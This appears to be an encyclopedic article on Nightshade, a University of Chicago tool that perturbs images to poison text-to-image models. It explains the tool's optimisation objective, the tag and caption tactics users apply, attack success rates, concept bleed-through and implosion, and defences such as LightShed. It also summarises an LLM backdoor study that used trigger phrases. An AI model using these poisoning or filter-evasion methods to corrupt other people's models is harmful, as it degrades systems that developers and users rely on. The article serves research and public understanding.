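# Nightshade: poisoning images to deter unlicensed AI training

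## How image generators are trained, and what Nightshade is

Nightshade is a method, and a free program, for altering pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong meaning for a word. A generator trained on enough of these pictures may draw a cat when asked for a dog. Shan, Ding and colleagues described the method in *Nightshade* (2023). They work in a computer security group at the University of Chicago led by Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, where Shawn Shan, the first author, was then a doctoral student. The group released the program in January 2024, mainly for artists who object to AI companies training on their work without permission. The program is meant to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to use.

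### Learning from captions

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. The models discussed here are diffusion models. During training, the software adds random noise to a captioned image in steps until little of the image remains, and teaches a network to remove the noise using the caption as a guide. After enough training, the network can turn pure noise into a new picture that follows a prompt.

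Stable Diffusion, the openly available model behind much of the research on poisoning, does this on a compressed version of the image rather than on its pixels. A feature extractor first turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers, called features. In the early versions, a picture 512 pixels square, with 786,432 colour values, becomes 16,384 numbers, and a decoder turns such numbers back into pixels at the end. Shan (2025), in the doctoral dissertation *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, describes the training in symbols. Let x be a training image, s its caption and Φ the feature extractor. Training adjusts a generator G until G(s), the features it produces from the caption, match Φ(x), the features of the image. A diffusion model learns this match indirectly. The network receives a noisy copy z of Φ(x), the noise level t and the caption s, and training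 minimises the average of ‖ε − ε′(z, t, s)‖², the squared gap between the actual noise ε and the network's estimate ε′.

The training procedure doesn't check whether captions are true. The generator learns to associate the word "dog" with whatever features accompany it. Because it learns from an image's features, Φ(x), rather than from the picture as a person sees it, an image that looks like a dog to people but has the features of a cat will have the same effect in training as a cat captioned "dog". Nightshade depends on this difference between what people see and what the generator learns from. Researchers use the term "perturbation" for a small change to the pixels, computed to alter how a model represents an image while people see little difference.

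The captions come from the web. LAION-5B, the best-known public collection, holds the addresses of more than five billion images with their ALT-text, the short description a website attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. According to Shan, the collection draws on three billion web pages, and its filters do little more than remove very short captions and pairs whose text and image do not match.

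The usual tool for judging that match is CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each produces a list of numbers of the same length. CLIP is trained to make the lists similar for an image and its own caption and different for mismatched pairs, so the similarity of two lists serves as a score for how well a caption fits a picture. The makers of LAION-5B used this score to remove poorly matched pairs. The first versions of Stable Diffusion also use CLIP's text network to process prompts. Shan and colleagues use CLIP to check automatically whether the pictures that a poisoned model generates for "dog" still show dogs.

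Developers can train a new model from scratch or update an existing one on newly collected data, which is called continuous training. The cost of training from scratch pushes them towards continuous training. Stable Diffusion 1.4 took more than 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about seventeen years on a single processor. As Shan notes, versions 1.5 and 2.1 started from earlier versions, and SDXL 1.0 started from SDXL 0.9. The two methods present different obstacles to poisoning. A model trained from scratch starts with no learned concept of a dog, but its training data will include many unpoisoned dog pictures along with the poisoned ones. A model in continuous training can already generate dogs well, so the poison has to override what it has learned. A picture posted today cannot change a model that has finished training unless the developer updates it on newly scraped data.

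### What artists object to

None of this requires the consent of the people who made the pictures. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) recounts an online meeting of artists in 2022 at which Greg Rutkowski, an illustrator for games such as Magic: The Gathering, described searching for his own name and finding AI imitations. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* reports that Zhao has since said up to 150,000 prompts a month use Rutkowski's name on one commercial generator, Midjourney.

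Some of this copying needs only the base model, the general-purpose model that a company trains and everyone then uses. Copying a less famous artist usually requires fine-tuning the base model, which means training it further on a small set of that artist's works. Ten to twenty images are enough, and Shan says this takes under twenty minutes on a cheap graphics card.

AI companies have offered opt-out lists to which artists can add their works, and website owners can use a file named robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. Shan and colleagues object that these opt-outs cannot be enforced or verified. A crawler's operator decides whether to honour the request, and an artist who has opted out cannot inspect the training data of a closed commercial model to check whether the company complied. Even when a model's output looks copied, it is hard to prove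 which images it was trained on.

Shan also describes practical problems with opt-outs in the dissertation. Most platforms strip out the metadata in which an artist might have recorded a refusal. A request on one website does not cover copies elsewhere, so the artist has to find every copy and opt out again. Opting out after a model has been trained does not change that model. Shan therefore takes the low use of opt-outs as evidence that they are awkward, and warns against reading it as consent. Shan is promoting a rival remedy, but the central complaint holds regardless, because robots.txt is a convention with no technical force and some crawlers ignore it.

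### Poisoning, Glaze and Nightshade

Data poisoning means adding altered examples to a model's training data to change what the model learns. For a text-to-image model, a poison sample is an altered image and its caption. The idea is older than image generators. Researchers had studied it mostly on classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, and had distinguished several kinds of attack. These include backdoor attacks, which leave a classifier working normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and indiscriminate attacks, which are meant to make the classifier worse overall.

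These attacks seemed to need a large share of the training set. Shan and colleagues cite 5% for backdoors and 20% for indiscriminate attacks. For a collection the size of LAION-5B, that would be 250 million and a billion images, far more than any group of artists could supply. Models trained on billions of images therefore seemed to be protected by the size of their training sets alone. The Nightshade paper disputes this, claiming that a few hundred images can be enough to corrupt a single concept, meaning a word for an object or style that a prompt can ask for. The older percentages may never have been the right comparison, because corrupting a whole classifier is a much bigger task than corrupting what a model generates for one word, such as "dog".

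The group had earlier built Fawkes, which alters photographs of faces so that facial recognition systems trained on them fail to identify the person. In 2022 Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator, wrote to ask whether Fawkes could protect art. It could not, but Van Deun's message led Zhao to attend the artists' meeting. There, according to Chicago magazine, the painter Karla Ortiz wished for a tool that would return pictures of bananas to anyone who typed Ortiz's name into a prompt. In March 2023 the group released Glaze, a more defensive tool that led to its work on poisoning.

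Glaze alters a picture so that a model detects a different style in it. In an example on the University of Chicago project's website, a realistic charcoal portrait looks unchanged to people, but a model detects a style like Jackson Pollock's. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a dozen such portraits to imitate the artist gets the wrong style. The developers say Glaze works less well, or not at all, for styles that base models have already learned, such as impressionism or Van Gogh's. They offer it for free but keep the code closed to make it harder to attack.

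Nightshade targets the base model by changing the content that the model detects in a picture. The attacker, here the artist, picks a destination concept, which is the wrong thing that the model should draw. If "car" is the poisoned concept and "cow" is the destination, a base model trained on enough poisoned images should produce cow-like cars for every user who asks for a car, including those who have never heard of the artist and would never copy any artist's work.

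The two tools therefore protect different things, and users easily confuse them. Glazing a picture is meant to protect its artist against imitation of their style from the day the picture goes online. A single shaded picture (the developers' word for one that Nightshade has altered) does next to nothing for its artist. Shaded pictures have an effect only in large numbers, and only if an AI developer scrapes them and trains on them. This is why Nightshade's developers advise artists whose style someone might imitate not to post work that is shaded but not glazed. The advice appears on the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page, where the developers were still promising a combined tool "when ready" in May 2026.

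### Release and later history

The paper appeared as a preprint in late October 2023, and press coverage soon followed, including The Markup's *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023). The developers date version 1.0 of the program to January 18, 2024. The University of Chicago reported the initial demand on a news page headlined *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024). On April 2 the developers released version 1.0.2, which fixed a fault on Apple computers, and in May they presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main conferences in computer security.

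Development of Nightshade seems to have stopped at version 1.0.2, which was still the newest on the download page in May 2026. The project's home page, the University of Chicago's *Glaze*, announces version 2.2 of Glaze and still links to Nightshade, but lists no update to it. Glaze has meanwhile been changed to resist a published attack. The group remains active. Zhao and Zheng launched a nonprofit called ETCH in 2026, and Zhao lectured on both tools in Chicago that September, at an event advertised in IEEE's *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*.

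Many download figures combine Nightshade and Glaze. The last separate count for Nightshade is from March 2025, when Chicago magazine reported more than 2 million downloads of Nightshade and more than 5 million of Glaze. In mid-2025 the University of Cambridge put the combined total at almost nine million. By May 2026 it had passed 13 million, from more than 160 countries, according to the University of Chicago's *Unmasking AI Music*, an article about a later project of the group. If the ratio of March 2025 still held, Nightshade would account for a little under four million of those, but that is a guess. Some people will have installed the program and never used it, and others may have poisoned hundreds of images, so the counts measure interest but are a poor guide to how many poisoned images are on the web.

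### Using the program

Nightshade runs on the user's own computer, either a Windows PC or a Mac with an Apple processor. It needs about 4 gigabytes of storage for machine-learning libraries and models, which it shares with Glaze if the user has both. According to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, users should finish any resizing or watermarking before they load one or more images and choose the settings.

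The most important setting is the tag. The program analyses the picture and proposes a word for what it shows, which the user can correct. The tag has to be a single term, since each image can poison only one concept. The developers suggest "girl" for a photograph of a girl in a forest, but "supergirl" for a picture of Supergirl. The tag matters because the attack is strongest when all the poisoned pictures of one concept have the features of the same other concept. If one artist's cars had the features of cows and another's had the features of teapots, the pictures would affect the model less than if both artists' cars had the features of cows.

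Nightshade changes only the pixels, but a poison sample also needs a caption. The developers ask users to put the tag in the ALT text, the caption, or elsewhere near the image, where a scraper will pick it up. They also advise against announcing that an image is shaded, because a company could then find it and filter it out.

Two further settings control the strength of the poison. "Intensity" sets how much the program may change the picture, and "Render quality" sets how long it searches for the best perturbation within that limit. The search is much faster with a suitable Nvidia graphics card, but the program also runs on an ordinary processor. The developers warn that on a processor, a 20-minute job can take five hours if the user leaves a browser or game open. People who want both kinds of protection have to run the two programs one after the other, Nightshade first. The tools interfere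 with each other somewhat, which may leave more visible marks on the picture. Scientific American described an artist who spends hours on each image using both, with no benefit for work that companies have already scraped.

The marks are most visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, which have little texture to hide them. This is a problem for cartoonists and many digital illustrators. The developers, quoted in Creative Bloq's *It's a watershed moment*, offer a low-intensity setting in response. They point out that weaker poison does not harm the picture's owner, since the purpose is to disrupt models. However, each picture then contributes less to the attack.

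## The authors' case that a few hundred images can corrupt a concept

The training set of a large image generator holds hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small share of them concern any one word. Shan and colleagues call this "concept sparsity", and their case starts from it. To change what a model draws for "dog", an attacker has to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs and closely related things, such as puppies and wolves, while unrelated pictures, such as those of teapots, hardly matter.

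In *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models*, the first version of the Nightshade paper, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) measured how sparse concepts are in training data by counting words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a part of LAION-5B that developers often use for training. They treated each noun as a concept and put the dataset's size at 600 million image-caption pairs. More than 92% of the concepts each appear in under 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 images. "Dog" appears in about 0.1%. Words that people often use in prompts are also sparse. Ten that they sampled from the most common Midjourney prompts averaged 0.07%, ranging from 0.22% for "night" to 0.0087% for "alien", or about 52,000 images.

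Counting a single word understates the clean data, since pictures captioned "puppy" also affect what a model learns about dogs. The group therefore also counted related words. They ran each word through CLIP's text network and treated two words as related if the straight-line distance between the resulting lists of numbers was below 4.8, a threshold based on the distances between synonyms. Even with related words included, more than 92% of concepts each account for under 0.2% of the images. But some concepts are not sparse by this count. "Portrait" rises from 0.17% to 3.28%, or nearly 20 million images, and would presumably be much harder to corrupt than "alien", which reaches only 0.012%.

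### The dirty-label test

The group first tried a dirty-label attack, which uses plainly mismatched pairs such as a cat picture captioned "dog". They collected captions that contained the target word ("dog" in this example) but not the destination word ("cat"), and paired them with pictures that showed the destination but not the target.

One of the models in this test was trained from scratch on a million pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean images for each targeted concept and its relatives. Adding 500 mismatched pairs made the model draw the wrong thing 77% of the time according to a CLIP classifier, and 82% according to human raters. Adding 1,000 raised these rates to 92% and 98%. The group also updated three existing models, already trained on an average of 986,000 clean images per concept. For these models, the success rate was about 85% with 750 mismatched pairs and over 90% with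 1,000. Concepts with fewer clean images were easier to corrupt, which is consistent with the argument. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture and an object only part of it.

These numbers are tiny compared with a million pairs, but not compared with the number of clean images of the concept. For the model trained from scratch, 500 mismatched pairs added to 2,260 clean images made up 18% of its training examples of the concept. That is close to the 20% that older research gave for attacks on whole classifiers. So sparsity seems to shrink the set of examples the attacker has to contaminate, without greatly lowering the share that must be poison.

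The result for existing models looks more dramatic because it compares 750 poison pairs with 986,000 clean images from the earlier training. The poison arrived in a later update of about 100,000 new pairs. If a typical concept made up the same share of the update as of the earlier data, the update would have contained only about 160 clean images of it, and the poison would have outnumbered them by more than four to one.

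A dirty-label attack is also easy to catch, because a person or an automatic filter can detect the mismatch between picture and caption. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) describe another obstacle in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, a later paper from the same group. Vision-language models, which produce text about an image, now write the captions for training sets. A cat picture labelled "dog" would probably get a new caption about a cat.

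### From "dog" to "cat"

Nightshade is meant to fix both problems, by needing fewer samples and by using pictures that look as if they match their captions. During training, each captioned image produces a gradient, an adjustment to the model's parameters with a direction and a size. Ordinary dog pictures and their captions also include other things, such as beaches, sofas and owners, so the adjustments point in many directions and partly cancel. If every poison sample pairs a plain reference to a dog with the plain features of a cat, the adjustments all point the same way and add up. A small, consistent set of images can therefore outweigh a larger, noisier one.

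An attacker with no access to the training run can't compute these gradients, so Shan and colleagues choose captions and images that should make them large and consistent. The attacker might, for example, want "dog" to produce cats.

The attacker starts with a large collection of captioned pictures of real dogs. A text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers, processes each caption and the single word "dog". The attacker ranks the captions by their cosine similarity to "dog", a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and keeps the top 5,000, which are the captions most purely about dogs. The attacker then draws as many as needed at random, so that a defender can't simply repeat the selection.

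Next, the attacker prompts a clean image generator with "a photo of cat" to make one cat picture for each caption. Shan and colleagues call these anchor images. They generate the pictures instead of using photographs from the web because a generator tends to produce a prototypical cat with less clutter.

Finally, the attacker takes the real dog photograph that belongs to each caption and alters it until its features resemble those of an anchor. In symbols, the program looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

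‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here x is the dog photograph, a is the cat anchor, and F is the feature extractor (Φ in the description of training above). The first term is the squared distance between the features of the altered dog photograph and those of the cat anchor. The second term limits the visible change. LPIPS measures how different two images look, with identical images scoring 0. It compares the internal features of a vision network because these follow human judgement better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The number p is the permitted change, which the group set at 0.07, and α sets the size of the penalty for exceeding it. Below that limit the second term is zero, so only the first term affects the search. The penalty is not a strict cap, so a finished picture could presumably end up slightly over 0.07.

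The search took 500 steps and an average of 94 seconds per image on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card. Developers normally keep the feature extractor fixed while they train the generator, so training does not stop the extractor from representing the dog as a cat.

### How the group tested it

The tests used the same four models as the dirty-label attack. The group trained one from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public set of 3.3 million, and each training run took eight days on an Nvidia A100. They updated three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, on new pairs from LAION-5B. Shan and colleagues say this update used 100,000 pairs in the main text but 50,000 in an appendix. The smaller figure would make the attack easier, since 200 poison samples would be mixed with half as many clean images.

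The researchers attacked 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects from COCO, a standard image dataset, and 30 art styles, from cubism to anime. For each, they randomly picked another concept from the same category that the poisoned model should produce instead. They then prompted the model for 1,000 pictures of the original concept and used CLIP to sort each picture into one of the 91 objects or 30 styles. The attack success rate is the share of pictures that CLIP sorted into a different concept from the one requested. A prompt for a dog that yields a cow therefore counts as a success even if the attacker wanted a cat. Even unpoisoned models have a success rate of up to 8% by this measure.

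As a check on CLIP, 185 people recruited through the research platform Prolific each rated, on a five-point scale, how accurately the prompt described 20 of the pictures. Either of the two lowest ratings counted as a successful attack. The attacks' success rates were generally higher when measured by people's ratings than by CLIP, so the results are unlikely to be an artefact of the classifier.

### Results for a single concept

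With 50 poison samples, the attack succeeded 70 to 80% of the time. With 200, it succeeded more than 84% of the time on all four models. Shan and colleagues estimate that Nightshade needs less than a fifth as many samples as the dirty-label attack. Even the pictures that CLIP still classified as dogs were often poor, and one showed a dog with six legs. Raters judged only 40% of these pictures usable after 25 poison samples, and 20% after 50.

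The poison also worked on more elaborate prompts. The group wrote over 300 prompts for each concept, such as a blue dog or a dog in the Amazon rainforest for "dog", and the success rate on Stable Diffusion XL stayed between 89% and 91%. They also looked at the model's cross-attention layers, which link the words of a prompt to regions of the picture. The region linked to "hat" is shaped like a hat in a clean model, but like a banana after 200 poison samples with "banana" as the destination.

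A developer might hope to avoid the poison by rewording prompts, for example by replacing "dog" with "big puppy". Bleed-through, the spread of the poison to related concepts that nobody targeted, makes this difficult. The group measured it on Stable Diffusion XL, using the same distance between words as in the sparsity counts:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in this range, on average | Success with 100 samples | With 200 | With 300 |
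|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The rates in the last row are no higher than the error rate of a clean model, so poisoning one concept did not affect most of the vocabulary. (Elsewhere the paper gives 91% instead of 96% for this model with 200 samples, so differences of a few points mean little.) Poisoning "fantasy art" also corrupted prompts for paintings by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan, although the two phrases are far apart in CLIP's text features, so distance does not capture every connection between phrases. Prompts for Van Gogh's style still worked.

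A later paper, *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025), supports the finding with a different kind of attack, which tries to poison models so that harmless prompts produce unsafe images. The effect also spread to prompts that nobody had targeted, and conceptual similarity was an important factor. The spread is a drawback for that attack because it makes the poison easier to notice, but it is mostly an advantage for artists who want poisoned data to be expensive for developers.

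In the tests above, the attacker computed the perturbations with the clean version of the model under attack. An artist can't know which model a scraper will train, so Shan and colleagues also made poison with each of the four models and tested it on the other three. With 200 samples, the success rate ranged from 72% to 90%. The lowest figure came from poison made with the small model trained from scratch and tested on Stable Diffusion XL. Poison made with Stable Diffusion XL transferred best, with success rates of 88% or more. Some of this success may be due to parts the models share. In another paper from the Chicago group, *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) note that Stable Diffusion 2 uses the same image encoder as version 1, and that XL uses a retrained one of the same design. A commercial model with a very different encoder would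 be a harder test.

Shan and colleagues also found that the poison lasted, with a success rate of 84% after a poisoned model had trained on 200,000 further clean images. Sparsity probably helps here too. If 0.1% of captions mention dogs, a random batch of 200,000 images contains only about 200 with such captions. A developer who knew that "dog" was the problem could collect many more clean dog images. The number of poison samples needed also grows with the amount of clean data on the concept, and the largest of these training runs was hundreds of times smaller than a commercial one.

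### Poisoning many concepts at once

Separate attacks can coexist in one model. When the group poisoned "dog" to produce cats and "fantasy art" to produce impressionism, a prompt containing both terms produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style. But with enough separate attacks, the model started to fail on everything.

The group poisoned randomly chosen nouns in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 samples each and measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. Lower scores are better. The score rose from 15.0 for the clean model to 28.5 with 100 poisoned concepts, 39.6 with 250, and 47.4 with 500. A generator from 2017 scored 35.5, and random noise scored 49.4. Prompts as general as "a person" and "a painting" produced badly damaged images, though the group had not targeted them. In the model trained from scratch, similar damage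 required 500 poisoned concepts.

Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 samples each takes 25,000 images, not a few hundred. With 100,000 clean images in the update, that is a fifth of the combined data, as much as the older attacks on whole classifiers needed. If the update had only 50,000 clean pairs, it would be a third. The model trained from scratch is a stronger case, since 500 concepts with 100 samples each would be only about 5% of its data.

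In the first version of the paper, Shan and colleagues wrote that they did not yet fully understand the cause. They suspected that the poison damages coarse features that many concepts share. For example, a model may settle on a medium-sized animal before refining it into a dog, so poison aimed at dogs could also slightly damage its images of other animals.

Ding and colleagues offer a fuller explanation, which they call model implosion. They treat training as matching two maps, one of texts and one of images, in which similar items lie close together. The captioned images show which point on one map belongs to which point on the other. Ding and colleagues then define the alignment difficulty of a training set with N pairs of images xᵢ and captions yᵢ. Writing w for a weight between 0 and 1, it is

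(w/N) · Σ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − w)/N²) · Σ |D(xᵢ, xₖ) − D(yᵢ, yₖ)|

where D is a distance computed from CLIP features. The first sum runs over all pairs and is large when pictures fit their captions badly. The second compares every pair with every other, and is large when similar pictures have dissimilar captions or the reverse. The group gave the first part most of the weight, with w = 0.8.

Poisoning one concept barely changes this number, because the bad pairs are such a small part of the data. The model can learn that "dog" means cat about as easily as it learned the truth. When many concepts are poisoned, the contradictions accumulate. "Dog" is paired with both dogs and cats, "cat" with both cats and chairs, and so on. Ding and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, poison can be arranged so that the difficulty rises with each added concept. They conjecture that beyond some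 point the model can no longer fit the data and learns a weighted average of the conflicting images, which resembles nothing in particular. The cross-attention maps fit this account, since those for unpoisoned words such as "seashell" became scattered noise. But the collapse remains a conjecture, and the theory doesn't predict how much poison would cause it in a given model.

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50,000 training pairs, with 40 poison samples per concept. The researchers dropped FID because they considered it an unreliable measure of visual quality. Instead, they counted an image as usable if it passed thresholds for both matching its prompt and looking good.

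| Poisoned concepts | Poisoned share of the data | Difficulty, dirty-label | Usable images | Difficulty, Nightshade | Usable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 88% | 0.441 | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 58% | 0.446 | 66% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 42% | 0.453 | 55% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 36% | 0.465 | 47% |

Within each type of attack, damage rises with measured difficulty, as the theory predicts, but this pattern does not hold across the two types. Nightshade poison in 500 concepts has a lower measured difficulty than dirty-label poison in 100, yet does more damage. A likely reason is that the measure relies on CLIP, while Nightshade's perturbations target the generator's own feature extractor and change CLIP's representation of an image much less than the extractor's. The measure would then miss part of the contradiction that the generator has to learn.

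When Nightshade attacked 100 concepts with 40 samples each, 81% of the images for poisoned concepts still matched their prompts, compared with 72% for unpoisoned concepts. This seems inconsistent with the earlier results from Shan and colleagues, who reported failure rates of 70 to 80% with only ten more samples per concept. They used a different model and a different test, and a picture can pass a fixed threshold for "dog" while looking more like a cat, so this isn't a failed replication. But it does suggest that 40 samples per concept cause general damage without much effect on the particular word they target.

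Newer models were not consistently more robust. With dirty-label poison in 100 concepts, only 18% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 were usable, and many were a single block of colour. Stable Diffusion XL's share of usable images dropped to 50%, below that of version 1.5, but it did slightly better than 1.5 when 250 concepts were poisoned. Ding and colleagues suspect that the newer models' components for converting between pixels and features work poorly on the meaningless features a collapsing generator produces, because those components were trained on higher-quality pictures.

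## The technical case against relying on Nightshade

### How much poison a large training set needs

The claim that a few hundred images can corrupt a concept depends on how many clean images of that concept the model also learns from. In the model they trained from scratch on a million pairs, Shan and colleagues found that the poison needed for a successful attack grew linearly with the clean data, at about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. Commercial training sets are hundreds of times larger. Applying the same 2% to the frequencies the group measured in LAION-Aesthetic gives a rough estimate for a model trained from scratch on 600 million pairs:

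| Concept | Share of images, including related words | Related clean images | Poison samples at 2% | Poison samples at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alien" | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,400 | 6,400 |
| "Fantasy" | 0.047% | 280,000 | 5,600 | 25,000 |
| Any concept at 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2 million | 24,000 | 106,000 |
| "Portrait" | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 | 1.7 million |

The last column is there because 2% may be optimistic. In the training data for the million-pair model, a typical concept had 2,260 related clean images, so 2% is about 45 poison samples. The group's best-known results used 200, or about 9%.

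By these numbers, a determined community of artists could corrupt "alien" but probably not "portrait". More than 92% of concepts fall below the 0.2% row. But these estimates extrapolate from a small model by a factor of 600, so the true figures could be several times higher or lower. For instance, larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which would help the attacker.

A small update to an existing model is much easier to poison only if the developer draws it from places where shaded pictures are common, such as portfolio sites for artists. An update of 100,000 pairs contains only about 100 new clean pictures captioned as dogs, so 100 poison samples would equal them in number. In the experiments, the researchers put the poison into the update themselves, but artists can only post pictures and wait for them to be scraped. A scraper that samples the web at random will collect shaded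 dogs in proportion to their share of all dog pictures. If that share is 1%, an update with 100 dog pictures will include about one shaded dog.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports a result from language models that appears to contradict the idea that the amount of poison has to grow with the training set. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random fragments of words. When the attack worked, the models produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250,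 although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

The difference probably lies in the trigger. A trigger phrase rarely or never appears in the clean data, so adding more clean text adds few or no examples that conflict with the poison. By contrast, "dog" would appear in about 600,000 captions in a set of 600 million, and nearly all of those pictures would show real dogs. An artist could get closer to the trigger case by poisoning a rarely used word, but few people would then see the damage.

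*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes another experiment with a narrow aim. Researchers replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of a dataset of 400 million, or 0.00025% of the total, and a CLIP-style model trained on the result misclassified one chosen picture 60% of the time. That attack did not have to change anything else the model knew about the category, whereas Nightshade has to change what the model draws whenever anyone asks for a dog.

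### Whether separate users' poison adds up

In the experiments, all the poison samples for a concept had the same destination. Independent users of the program can't arrange this, because they set only the tag and the program picks the destination. According to the University of Chicago's user guide, Nightshade "should make the same changes to all images of a particular concept". This seems to mean that every copy of the program uses the same destination for a given tag, but the guide doesn't state this, and outsiders can't look it up because the code is closed.

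Even if each tag has a fixed destination, users may choose different tags for similar pictures. When The Phoblographer tried the program, it correctly proposed "boats" for one photograph, but it proposed tags only for single images, so an artist who shades a whole portfolio at once gets no suggestions. Another artist might tag a similar picture "ship" or "harbour", and it's unclear from the guide whether related tags share a destination. Maruccia reports in *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping, is now available* that the tool works best when groups use it, but the tag is the only way it lets them coordinate.

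The pictures will also be less suitable than the ones Shan and colleagues selected for their captions, because artists apply Nightshade to whatever they have made. A picture titled "Sunday morning" may show a dog, its owner and a sofa, and a model that trains on it will learn less about the word "dog". Nobody seems to have measured how much weaker the attack becomes with ordinary artwork and captions.

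Users also depend on the program's choice of feature extractor, which may not match the developer's. In the original tests, poison made with one model worked well against the others. However, Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on Nightshade, later wrote that poison of this type made with one model would probably have little effect on others. They made the remark in passing, to motivate a different attack, and it is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. They may have been thinking of newer models, which share fewer parts with each other than the ones in the original tests did. The program was last updated in April 2024, before the release of Stable Diffusion 3, Flux or Nvidia's SANA.

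### Filters that catch the poison

Shan and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack, using 300 poison samples per concept. One defence filters out images with a high training loss, which means the model's predictions fit them badly. Poison should have a high loss because it contradicts what a clean model has learned, but many unusual clean images do too. A filter that removed 10% of the clean data caught only 47% of the poison, and the remaining 159 samples kept the attack's success rate within 5% of its original level.

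A second filter scored how well each caption fitted its picture. With the same loss of clean data, it caught 89% of dirty-label poison but again only 47% of Nightshade's. The scoring model still recognises the dog in a shaded picture, because its image features differ from the ones Nightshade attacks. For the same reason, replacing every caption with an automatic one reduced the attack's success rate by less than 6%. The captioning model usually recognised the dog and supplied the word the attacker wanted next to the picture.

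These tests gave the attacker more poisoned samples than the attack needed. Losing half of 300 samples hardly matters if 100 would have been enough, but it would matter a great deal in a large training set, where the artists might barely reach the 2% they need. The filters were also general-purpose, looking for odd data of any kind. A developer can do better by studying Nightshade specifically, since anyone can download the program and produce as many shaded images as they like.

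Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues took this approach in *LightShed* (2025). They ran the public protection tools on clean images to obtain pairs of pictures with and without the perturbation. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. An ordinary autoencoder reproduces the whole picture, but this one learns to reproduce only the perturbation.

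*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the rest of the method, which is simple. Given an image x, the network estimates the perturbation, δ̂. The software computes the Shannon entropy of δ̂, which measures how varied its values are, and flags the image as protected if the entropy exceeds a threshold. It then subtracts the estimate to get a cleaned image, x − δ̂. This works because the perturbations have a regular structure that a network can learn, even though people barely notice them.

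Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. At that rate, a filter would miss fewer than one of the 1,400 poison samples in the estimate for "alien". It might still wrongly flag some clean pictures among 600 million images, but a developer could do without thousands of them. The LightShed result undercuts Shan's 2023 statement to The Markup that the group had designed the poison to be very hard to separate from good data.

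The researchers also report that LightShed removes the perturbation effectively, which would let developers train on the pictures again. The evidence for removal is weaker than the evidence for detection. In a later comparison, the method failed to clean pictures protected by Mist, another tool against style imitation. Its detector also depends on examples of the protection it is meant to detect, so a redesigned Nightshade might evade it until someone retrained it. However, Foerster and colleagues found that a single model could recognise several kinds of protection. They share the code only on request and for research, but a well-funded AI company could presumably build its own version from the paper. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use such tools "are still at risk", and the team presents the work as a way to encourage better protection.

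### Cleaning pictures with ordinary image editors

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) contains the comparison with Mist. It shares an author with the LightShed paper. The method needs no special training. The researchers gave protected pictures to general image-editing models with a prompt such as "Denoise the image", which removed a wide range of perturbations in eight case studies covering six protection schemes. In the Mist study, only six volunteers compared pictures generated by models trained on cleaned images. In at least 87% of pairs, they preferred the picture from the model whose training images were cleaned with OpenAI's GPT-4o rather than LightShed.

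None of the eight case studies involved Nightshade, so they are evidence only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close because Nightshade also relies on a small perturbation that has to survive whatever a developer does to the picture. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make two of the other schemes resistant by using the editing model when computing the perturbation. The protection survived cleaning in only 17% of the images for one scheme, and cleaning still worked against the other.

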